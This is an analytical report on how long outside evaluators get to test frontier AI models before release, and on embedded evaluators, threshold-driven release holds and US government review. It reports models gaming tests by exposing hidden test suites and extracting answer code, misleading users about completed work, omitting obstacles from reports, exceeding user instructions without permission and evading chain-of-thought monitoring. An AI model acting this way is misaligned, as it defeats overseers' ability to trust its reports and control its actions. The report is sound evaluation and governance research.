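More often, evaluators publish and attach caveats. METR said it did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, and it tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. It called its evaluation of Opus 5.5 preliminary. That evaluation used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, to help judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. Its scope was narrow, and METR said it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its policies or whether the model had particular alignment properties.

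Some models also take longer to evaluate than others. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed parts of a secret test suite, and in another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. Evaluators have to decide how to treat each such run, which usually requires someone to read it, so a model that cheats often may need a longer evaluation window.

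Anthropic wrote in the system card for Sonnet 4.5 that the evaluators had worked at "fairly short notice" and with "very rapid turnaround", which suggests that they were under pressure.

GPT-4 is the usual example of a more patient approach because OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before releasing it. One anonymous tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. Every window in the table after GPT-4o's was shorter than that. But this is one person's recollection, and evaluators were still inventing their methods in 2022. They now have prepared tasks and software and might find the same capabilities in an afternoon, though they could also miss a new kind of capability for which they have no test.

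Seven months did not guarantee the right access either. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested an unfinished version of GPT-4, and more time with that version would not have replaced access to the final one. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, ARC wrote that it would still need to test the final deployed version and do its own fine-tuning before it could judge the risks reliably.

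### Would longer windows find more?

Charnock and colleagues argue that more time would make evaluations more thorough. They assume that an evaluator assigns the same number of people regardless of an evaluation's length, so more weeks mean more hours of expert work. In their view, one to three weeks is enough to run existing benchmarks and basic attacks, which often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. Evaluators usually don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software that lets a model work as an agent, or repeat a test that broke.

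Short testing windows lead to *false negatives*, dangerous capabilities that a model has but testers don't find. Longer windows could also reduce *false positives*, in which testers overestimate a danger. A developer worried about delay might value this more than it seems to, because a false alarm could hold up a release for longer than a careful test would.

The European Union's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. METR's access to GPT-5 lasted that long only if it continued until the release, and every later window in the table with a stated length is shorter than 20 business days.

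The argument is plausible, but Charnock and colleagues support it mainly with evaluators' statements, earlier literature and expert discussions. They don't measure how many capabilities evaluators miss in one week but find in four. Someone could measure this by giving two similar teams the same model, stopping one after a week, and comparing their findings after a month. Without that experiment, nobody can say whether evaluators typically find a serious danger in the fourth week or only narrow the margin of error.

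Their own paper also gives the main objection, which is that a developer may change a model a good deal in the 20 business days before release, so an evaluator who starts early may examine something quite different from what customers get. Starting later avoids this but may delay the release, unless the developer finishes the model early. Longer evaluations also require more of the developer's staff to supervise them.

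The objection is weaker when an evaluator gets a series of checkpoints and can repeat its tests on the last one, as the hypothetical developer's evaluators did. GPT-4o's red-teamers received snapshots from different stages of training, starting about ten weeks before release. The developer still has to leave enough time after the last change to repeat the tests, but this may take only days even if building the tests took weeks.

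The length of the window also matters less if the evaluator has poor access to the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish *black-box* access, in which an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers, from access that lets it see or alter parts of the model's internal workings. Black-box access itself varies widely. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could read the model's raw *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before answering. This can show whether the model was unable or unwilling to do a task. An evaluator without it might spend a week trying to find this out.

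### Have windows become shorter?

The Financial Times reported that testing time at OpenAI fell from months to days. The table gives some support to a milder claim, that evaluation windows shrank from months to weeks between GPT-4 and 2025. But the GPT-4 entry is the date recruiting began, and GPT-4o's ten weeks cover a group of red-teamers, some of whom may have joined late. Neither is comparable to the days that METR or UK AISI spent on a particular model. GPT-5's window might also look long if OpenAI had published only the date it first contacted any outsider about the model.

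Comparing the same evaluator at the same developer is fairer, and it gives no single trend:

- METR had 6 and 12 days with the two o1 models in September 2024, 7 days with GPT-4.5, two to three weeks with o3, three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
- At Anthropic, METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week and had two working weeks with Opus 5.5 some 19 months later.
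- UK AISI had at most 7 days with Sonnet 4.5, 8 days with Opus 4.5 and 3 working days with Opus 4.6.
- CAISI had a week with both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

METR got more time in August 2025 than in late 2024, while UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell over about four months. Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the models also differed. UK AISI might reasonably need fewer days in January to test a small improvement on a model it had tested in November.

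The table can't safely support a stronger claim because it includes only models for which someone stated a duration, and many other models had outside tests of undisclosed length. Developers may be more likely to disclose long windows, which make them look careful, while evaluators may be more likely to disclose short ones, which excuse a thin report. The table doesn't show which bias is larger.

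A survey of AI companies suggests that the table is missing some longer windows. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) includes a question about the longest continuous period for which a company had given an outside evaluator access before deployment. The answers included "more than three weeks" and "more than two weeks". The table shows no window of more than three weeks for any model released in the first half of 2025. However, the companies were reporting on themselves, and their longest window may be much longer than their usual one.

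Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that evaluators had more time for some recent evaluations, but still often had only days when they needed weeks. That seems about right. The record since September 2024 is much stronger evidence that evaluation windows are short than that they keep getting shorter.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes these *embedded evaluators* as outsiders with access comparable to an employee's, who can watch a model develop during training and speak directly to staff.

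If this works, evaluators no longer need to wait for a finished model and then rush their tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model might act against its developer during internal use, long before anyone schedules a release. Other risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't examine by sending requests to a model. Doubling the time between the final checkpoint and release would not solve either problem.

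The companies have begun with a mixture of open-ended and fixed arrangements.

| Evaluator | Company | Timing | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Access began by 15 October 2026 | Risk assessment across the company |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Under way in October 2026 | The chemical and biological chapter of a Risk Report |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Announced 18 September 2026 | Red-teaming, alignment and safeguards |
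| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Four months | Whether models try to undermine their alignment or controls |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| METR | OpenAI | Announced 16 November 2026 | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Announced 16 November 2026 | The internal workings of models during training |

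METR has the broadest access at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like". Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risk. SecureBio is on a lower tier, covers a narrow subject and must get approval before it publishes.

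OpenAI's programme, set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is more limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will study models during training, testing and internal use over four months. That is several times longer than any recent pre-release window, but it is still a fixed period, and Apollo has to cover four large questions in it.

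*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce writes that this is not comparable to employee-level access. Its staff can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They can't publish results about internal-only models. If they find a problem in a model awaiting release, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full finding, but the public version will cover only released models. The terms Transluce has published don't require OpenAI to hold any release until Transluce has reported.

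Critics think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have narrow scopes and no access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported her criticism and OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but also found their access too limited. These restrictions also slow the evaluators' work. Under Apollo's agreement, if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, a step ordinary employees don't need to take with each other.

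Embedding can shorten preparation for a release test. An evaluator who already knows the monitoring systems, has built suitable tests and has seen earlier checkpoints should need fewer days with the final one. This would resemble the invented developer's early start, except that the evaluator could also see when the model had changed. The evaluator would still need some time with the version customers will get.

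In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. They recommend occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, automatic monitoring of fast-changing ones, and a separate review after a major event, such as a new release. They also note that developers can substantially influence the timing of assessments that use non-public information. Even an evaluator embedded at a company for a year could therefore get little time to test the final checkpoint before release.

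There is little evidence yet on how embedding evaluators in AI companies affects release dates. Anthropic has paused general release, so METR's team there currently has no general release to delay. Transluce's work at OpenAI was not due to begin until early December. So far, embedding has added a new form of assessment, mostly of training and internal use, but has not replaced the evaluation window before release. It may leave fewer researchers for pre-release evaluations, since METR is short of researchers and now has assessments at both companies.

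A separate METR review, which started well before the embedded programme and overlapped with it, suggests how long a deeper assessment can take. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and let it interview employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, models would improve about twice as much during an evaluation of the same length as they did a year earlier.

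METR was still uncertain after eleven weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the reasoning.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A ten-day test of a model through its programming interface would have been unlikely to settle this. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

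## What happens to the timetable when a model reaches a danger threshold?

When models reached a capability threshold in 2025 and 2026, the outcomes ranged from a release with no visible delay to a cancellation. The five cases in the table all come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which supplied nearly all the dates themselves.

| Model | First alarming result | Developer's judgement | Limited release | General release |
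|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Not public | Still undecided at release | None known | 22 May 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not public (staff had an early version on 24 February 2026) | Date not public | 7 April 2026 | None; Fable 5, of the same class, on 9 June |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not public | "Cannot rule out" Critical on 7 August 2026; confirmed on 1 September | 3 September | Due within days; exact date unclear |
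| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not public | Rejected by 28 September 2026 | None | None; GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic's held models | Not public | Date not public; hold disclosed on 30 November 2026 | Not public | None by early December |

Neither company published the date of the first alarming test result for any of these models, so outsiders can't calculate the full decision delay.

### Claude Opus 4

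Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and switched on stricter protections for it, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the same day. According to CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk*, Anthropic wanted to limit misuse of the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold that would require these protections.

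Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company's modelling suggested that a user might be able to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. But showing that a model can't help a novice do this is slow, because the most convincing evidence comes from studies with volunteers. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as if it had crossed the threshold, which allowed it to release the model before the evaluation was finished.

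This worked only because the protections were ready. Anthropic must have started building them before May, but it isn't clear how long before, or whether a finished Opus 4 was delayed until they were ready. The public dates would not show such a delay.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* raised another possibility, that Anthropic had released Opus 4 without first doing work it once promised. In 2023 the company committed to defining the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. The policy in force in May 2025, updated eight days before the release, had general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" originally promised. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. If that revision made the change, Anthropic didn't drop the promise in a last-minute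 rush to release Opus 4. Either way, the change removed a task that Anthropic would otherwise have had to finish before the release.

### Claude Mythos and Fable 5

Anthropic got an alarming result from testing Claude Mythos Preview but lacked the safeguards to deal with it. In about a month of tests, the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and other software without human help. One flaw in the OpenBSD operating system had gone unnoticed for 27 years. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities still had no fix when Anthropic announced the model.

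Anthropic had not reported how many of these vulnerabilities it had confirmed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, also pointed out that the company gave no false-positive rate and no comparison with established bug-finding tools. These are fair reasons to question how big the advance was, but they matter less for the release decision, because an attacker who checks a hundred false alarms and finds one real flaw can still exploit it.

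The earliest public date in Mythos Preview's timetable is 24 February 2026, when Anthropic gave its staff an early version. According to the model's system card, Anthropic first carried out a new kind of alignment review, which lasted 24 hours. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The long, networked tasks that concerned Anthropic had been hard to test in advance.

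On 7 April, 42 days after staff got access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It said it did not plan to release the model generally. The announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted, explained that Anthropic needed better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to launch new safeguards with an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk.

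Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber abilities, not because its Responsible Scaling Policy required it, so the model was never held at a formal threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had initially withheld from the public entirely. An unauthorised group still gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

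Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-level model for general use, on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reported that the US Commerce Department later ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. That order was separate from Anthropic's own hold.

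Amodei described the hold on 21 October in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. One was to keep Mythos-class models, which the company first had in February, from general release until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were in place. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote.

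Constantin's article put the hold at four months. It was 105 days, or about three and a half months, counting from 24 February, the publicly known date when staff got access. Anthropic may have had a working model in early February, before staff got access, which would make four months right.

Both figures overstate how long the safeguards took. Anthropic would have spent some of the first 42 days testing any new model. Fable 5 also differed from Mythos Preview by more than its added classifiers. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, so part of the 63 days between April and June may have gone to training and testing it, though the public dates don't show how much.

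A rival explanation for the hold is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to offer Mythos to everyone. The trade publication R&D World argued in April that this shortage had probably helped shape the decision. Anthropic had just stopped subscribers from using their Claude plans through third-party agent software, and the head of its coding product described capacity as something the company had to manage. The Claude website had been down for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days (98.73 per cent availability). Giving a demanding new model to a few partners, with $100 million in credits, would strain the system much less than opening it to the public.

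This is good evidence that Anthropic was short of capacity, but weaker evidence that the shortage caused the hold. A company short of capacity can also raise prices or limit usage, and Anthropic did charge twice as much for Fable 5 as for its previous flagship, Opus 4.8. The June release is more informative. *Behold Mythos!* notes that only Fable 5 had safety classifiers, while Mythos 5 went to selected partners. If capacity had been the only obstacle, Anthropic would not have needed to give the public a more restricted version. Capacity may still have affected the date. Anthropic could have had adequate safeguards in May and waited until June for more computers, or had enough computers in May and waited for the safeguards, and only its internal records would show which.

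### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, the higher of its two thresholds. On 1 September, it confirmed that the model had reached that level. Two days later, it began rolling Astra out to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get access within days.

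The wait was 27 days from the first announcement but only two from the second. OpenAI could hardly have built, tested and approved safeguards for a Critical model in two days, so it must have been working on them before it had settled whether Astra was Critical. Its framework gave it a reason to start early, because a Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development as well as at release. Testing and work on the safeguards probably overlapped for most of August. The public dates don't show which finished last, or when OpenAI's leadership approved the release.

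It is also unclear whether Astra came out late. OpenAI does not appear to have published an earlier target date, and the 27-day gap is about as long as METR had access to GPT-5 before its release.

The visible effect was narrower access. OpenAI gave the public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests and kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a guide published by a small technology site eight days after the launch, separated functions that were generally available from those in limited rollout, those behind an opt-in setting and those that OpenAI had only announced. The model's functions were therefore released at different times, and some were still unreleased when the guide appeared.

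Astra went from limited to general release in much less time than the 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. By then, developers had had five more months to work on cyber safeguards, which may account for much of the difference. OpenAI may also have been willing to accept more risk than Anthropic, and the dates alone don't show how much each factor mattered.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. It was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI confirmed that it would hold the model back. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

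TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* reports that the model had failed in two ways. It kept working beyond what the user had asked for, sometimes without permission, and it obscured what it had done and misled users about whether it had completed certain tasks. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* adds that the model had become more persistent. Persistence makes an agent more useful on long tasks, but it also makes it harder to tolerate an agent that ignores its limits.

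Both failures were on tests of how the model tended to behave when given a task. The tests did not measure how much harm it could enable, so neither failure means the model reached a capability threshold of the kind in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published the scores or the pass mark, so it is unclear how far the model fell short. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with the decision but argued that a private company should not be responsible for making it.

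Journalists disagreed about what OpenAI had decided to do with GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI would not release the model. Beaumont called it a delay, and TechRadar expected a modified version fairly soon. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the same day it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra does not appear to have come out by early December, and OpenAI has little reason to release it now that customers can use its successor.

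OpenAI cancelled the model, but for customers the effect was closer to a delay. Customers who expected a better Astra in October got one 17 to 47 days late, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned for the release.

GPT-6.2 Astra came 50 days after the cancellation, but this gap doesn't measure how long the repair took. OpenAI may have trained GPT-6.1 further or finished a separate model already under way. It also paused training of its most capable models for part of this time. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the scrapping as a step to establish stronger safeguards. However, in September OpenAI attributed the decision to the model's own behaviour, which a misuse classifier would not fix.

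It is also unclear how well OpenAI fixed that behaviour. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes passages of the system card in which OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller counterpart did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This resembles one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. Without GPT-6.1's scores, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the new model improves on it.

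GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. This seems right for the gate, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it, which makes its score weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same score from a model that doesn't.

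The new model also reached danger thresholds, but this caused no visible delay to its release. OpenAI rated it Critical for cyber capability, like GPT-6 Astra. It was also the first model OpenAI had released externally with a High rating for AI self-improvement. In response to the self-improvement rating, OpenAI increased its monitoring and checked the model's alignment. Mowshowitz doubted that these measures would be enough when it mattered most.

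### Anthropic's hold on new models

Amodei disclosed another hold on 30 November. Anthropic had "recently" paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

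In this case the safeguards failed the test. Anthropic has not named the models, given the capability results behind the decision, or specified which kinds of misuse the classifiers handle badly. So although Anthropic clearly made the release timing depend on the safeguards, outsiders have fewer dates for this hold than for any of the other cases.

The release hold ends when Anthropic decides that its classifiers are good enough. Johnson's article presents six weeks as the length of this hold, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and Scripps News both reported that figure for a separate decision to postpone training of Anthropic's next model.

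The start date is just as vague. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, so the hold either began after that or didn't cover these updates. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that Anthropic had put off the general release of "some" of its frontier models, which fits the second possibility. If so, customers may not have noticed that any models were missing.

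Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the company's delays. It mainly means the postponed training, but the complaint applies to the release hold too, since Anthropic never published the launch dates it says it pushed back. Amodei has a reason to publicise such decisions, because he argues that Anthropic can pull other companies towards responsible practices by setting an example, and that its record of giving up revenue supports this strategy. Anthropic seems unlikely to have invented the hold, since launches bring in money and it had listed its shares only eleven days earlier, but it could easily exaggerate the hold's size.

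### Do safeguards take longer than evaluation?

The Mythos case suggests that developers can find a dangerous ability faster than they can protect against it. One reason to expect this is that testers need to see a model carry out an attack only a few times to confirm the ability, while a classifier has to catch nearly every attempt without blocking too many ordinary users. Attackers also adapt to a classifier once they can probe it.

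Two of the five cases fit the pattern. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for about a month before it knew what the model could do, and released a model of the same class with safeguards nine weeks later. In November, it attributed the delay to its classifiers.

Opus 4 is evidence against the hypothesis, because Anthropic had the protections ready on the day of release but had not finished the evaluation. GPT-6 Astra could be evidence for or against it. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion that the model was Critical. It may have needed that time for more tests, or it may have known the answer earlier and waited to announce it until the safeguards were ready.

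The dates also show, at best, which job finished last, which may not be the one that took longest. Neither company published when it started building the safeguards in any of these cases, so nobody can properly test the hypothesis from the public record.

The evidence suggests that safeguards delay a release when a model gains a dangerous ability before its developer has prepared for it. The first such model may be delayed for a long time, but later models can use the same safeguards. Anthropic didn't have adequate cyber safeguards for Mythos Preview in April. It built them for Fable 5, then released Fable 5.2 without announcing a similar hold. OpenAI released a second Critical model in November, also with no visible delay for safeguards.

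The hold Anthropic disclosed on 30 November suggests that this advantage doesn't last. The company's classifiers had been good enough for its released models, but Amodei judged them inadequate for more capable ones. A developer that keeps improving its models may therefore have to wait for safeguards repeatedly, even if the type of danger stays the same.

Five cases can't show how often any of this happens. Long delays may be overrepresented because they get news coverage and executives may later cite them as proof of responsibility, whereas a threshold that caused no delay may get only a paragraph in a system card. None of the cases involves Google DeepMind, whose models may have followed a different pattern.

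GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't fit either version of the claim, because the fault was the model's tendency to exceed its instructions. A developer can build classifiers for a dangerous ability months before any of its models has it, but it can't correct a tendency like this until the model exists, and it may not know whether more training will work until it has tried. Delays caused by failed alignment tests may therefore be harder to plan for than those caused by capability results.

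## How do government reviews and legal deadlines change release dates?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to hold back Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra. In June 2026 the US government also began to affect release dates. It asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, and it issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 three days after releasing it. No federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, so officials relied on a request for GPT-5.6 and on export controls for Fable 5.

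### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 sets up a voluntary process for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as one. Only cyber capability matters, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the process. The benchmark is classified, so developers can't check a model against it themselves, but they can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.

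A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, but Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order has no criteria for choosing them. Section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit.

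The 30 days therefore precede limited release, not general release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), an NPR story, and Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* both wrongly described the period as coming before release to the public. If officials used all 30 days and the partners then had the model for 14 days before the public, the public would wait 44 days from the start of government access. The order does not limit how long the partner stage can last.

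It sets no minimum for the government's access either, and even a full 30 days may not delay the release. The hypothetical developer needed 35 days from the end of training to approval when its internal and outside testers worked at the same time. A 30-day government review that began when training ended would finish before that approval. With the early-snapshot arrangement, which took 21 days, the same review would delay the release by nine days unless officials also started on a snapshot.

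An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which could have added 55 days to the 35-day schedule. According to Prairie Public, the White House dropped plans to sign the order in May over concerns that it would interfere with innovation, and Trump said he worried about losing ground to China.

Agencies had 60 days to design the process, and an official confirmed on 3 August that they had finished (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the framework as of 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders can read the order, but they don't know whether participating developers have agreed to wait for the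 government's findings before releasing their models.

### Who tests models, and who can stop a release

CAISI, the US government's evaluator, still does the testing but is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It remains part of the Commerce Department. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that Trump had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The NSA sets the threshold for covered models and has its own Super Intelligence Security Center. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes guidance the two centers wrote together on AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing.

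CAISI cannot block a release, and Trump's executive order does not give it that power. It tests models under voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined later, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. But the Commerce Department controls exports, and in June it used that power against a model already on sale.

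The center is also very small. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in November that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. At the time, it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will influence its findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money. A team this small could easily become the shared bottleneck described in the queueing examples if several developers submitted models in the same month.

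### GPT-5.6

On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 released first to a short list of trusted partners. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

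OpenAI began the limited preview two days later. About 20 partners got access through Amazon's cloud service, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. OpenAI expected the preview to last a couple of weeks, according to The Information, as cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

It is unclear how much control the government had over the list of partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". He wrote publicly that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral.

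CAISI then ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, Axios reported that the Commerce Department had approved a broad launch. Reuters said in *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* that it could not immediately verify the report. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) described it as the first US frontier model cleared through a government access process.

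GPT-5.6's rollout was delayed by 13 days, during which trusted partners had access to it. Engadget compared this favourably with the 30 days in the executive order, but the order's 30 days would end before trusted partners got access. Agencies also hadn't finished the framework yet. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before 26 June but didn't say when, so the length of any delay before the preview is unknown.

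Some of the 13-day delay might have happened without the government's request. OpenAI planned to use the preview to check whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work and to continue red-teaming with outside experts. It also gave uncertainty about the model's cyber abilities as a reason for a phased release. But OpenAI said it was starting with a small group at the government's request, and it objected to making such a process the default because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. The government probably caused most of the delay, though only OpenAI knows what date it would otherwise have chosen.

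### Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government sent it a letter directing it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those on its staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) emphasises that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably check each user's nationality in real time. A company with working nationality checks might have kept serving American customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises developers to consider whether they need such checks and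 calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

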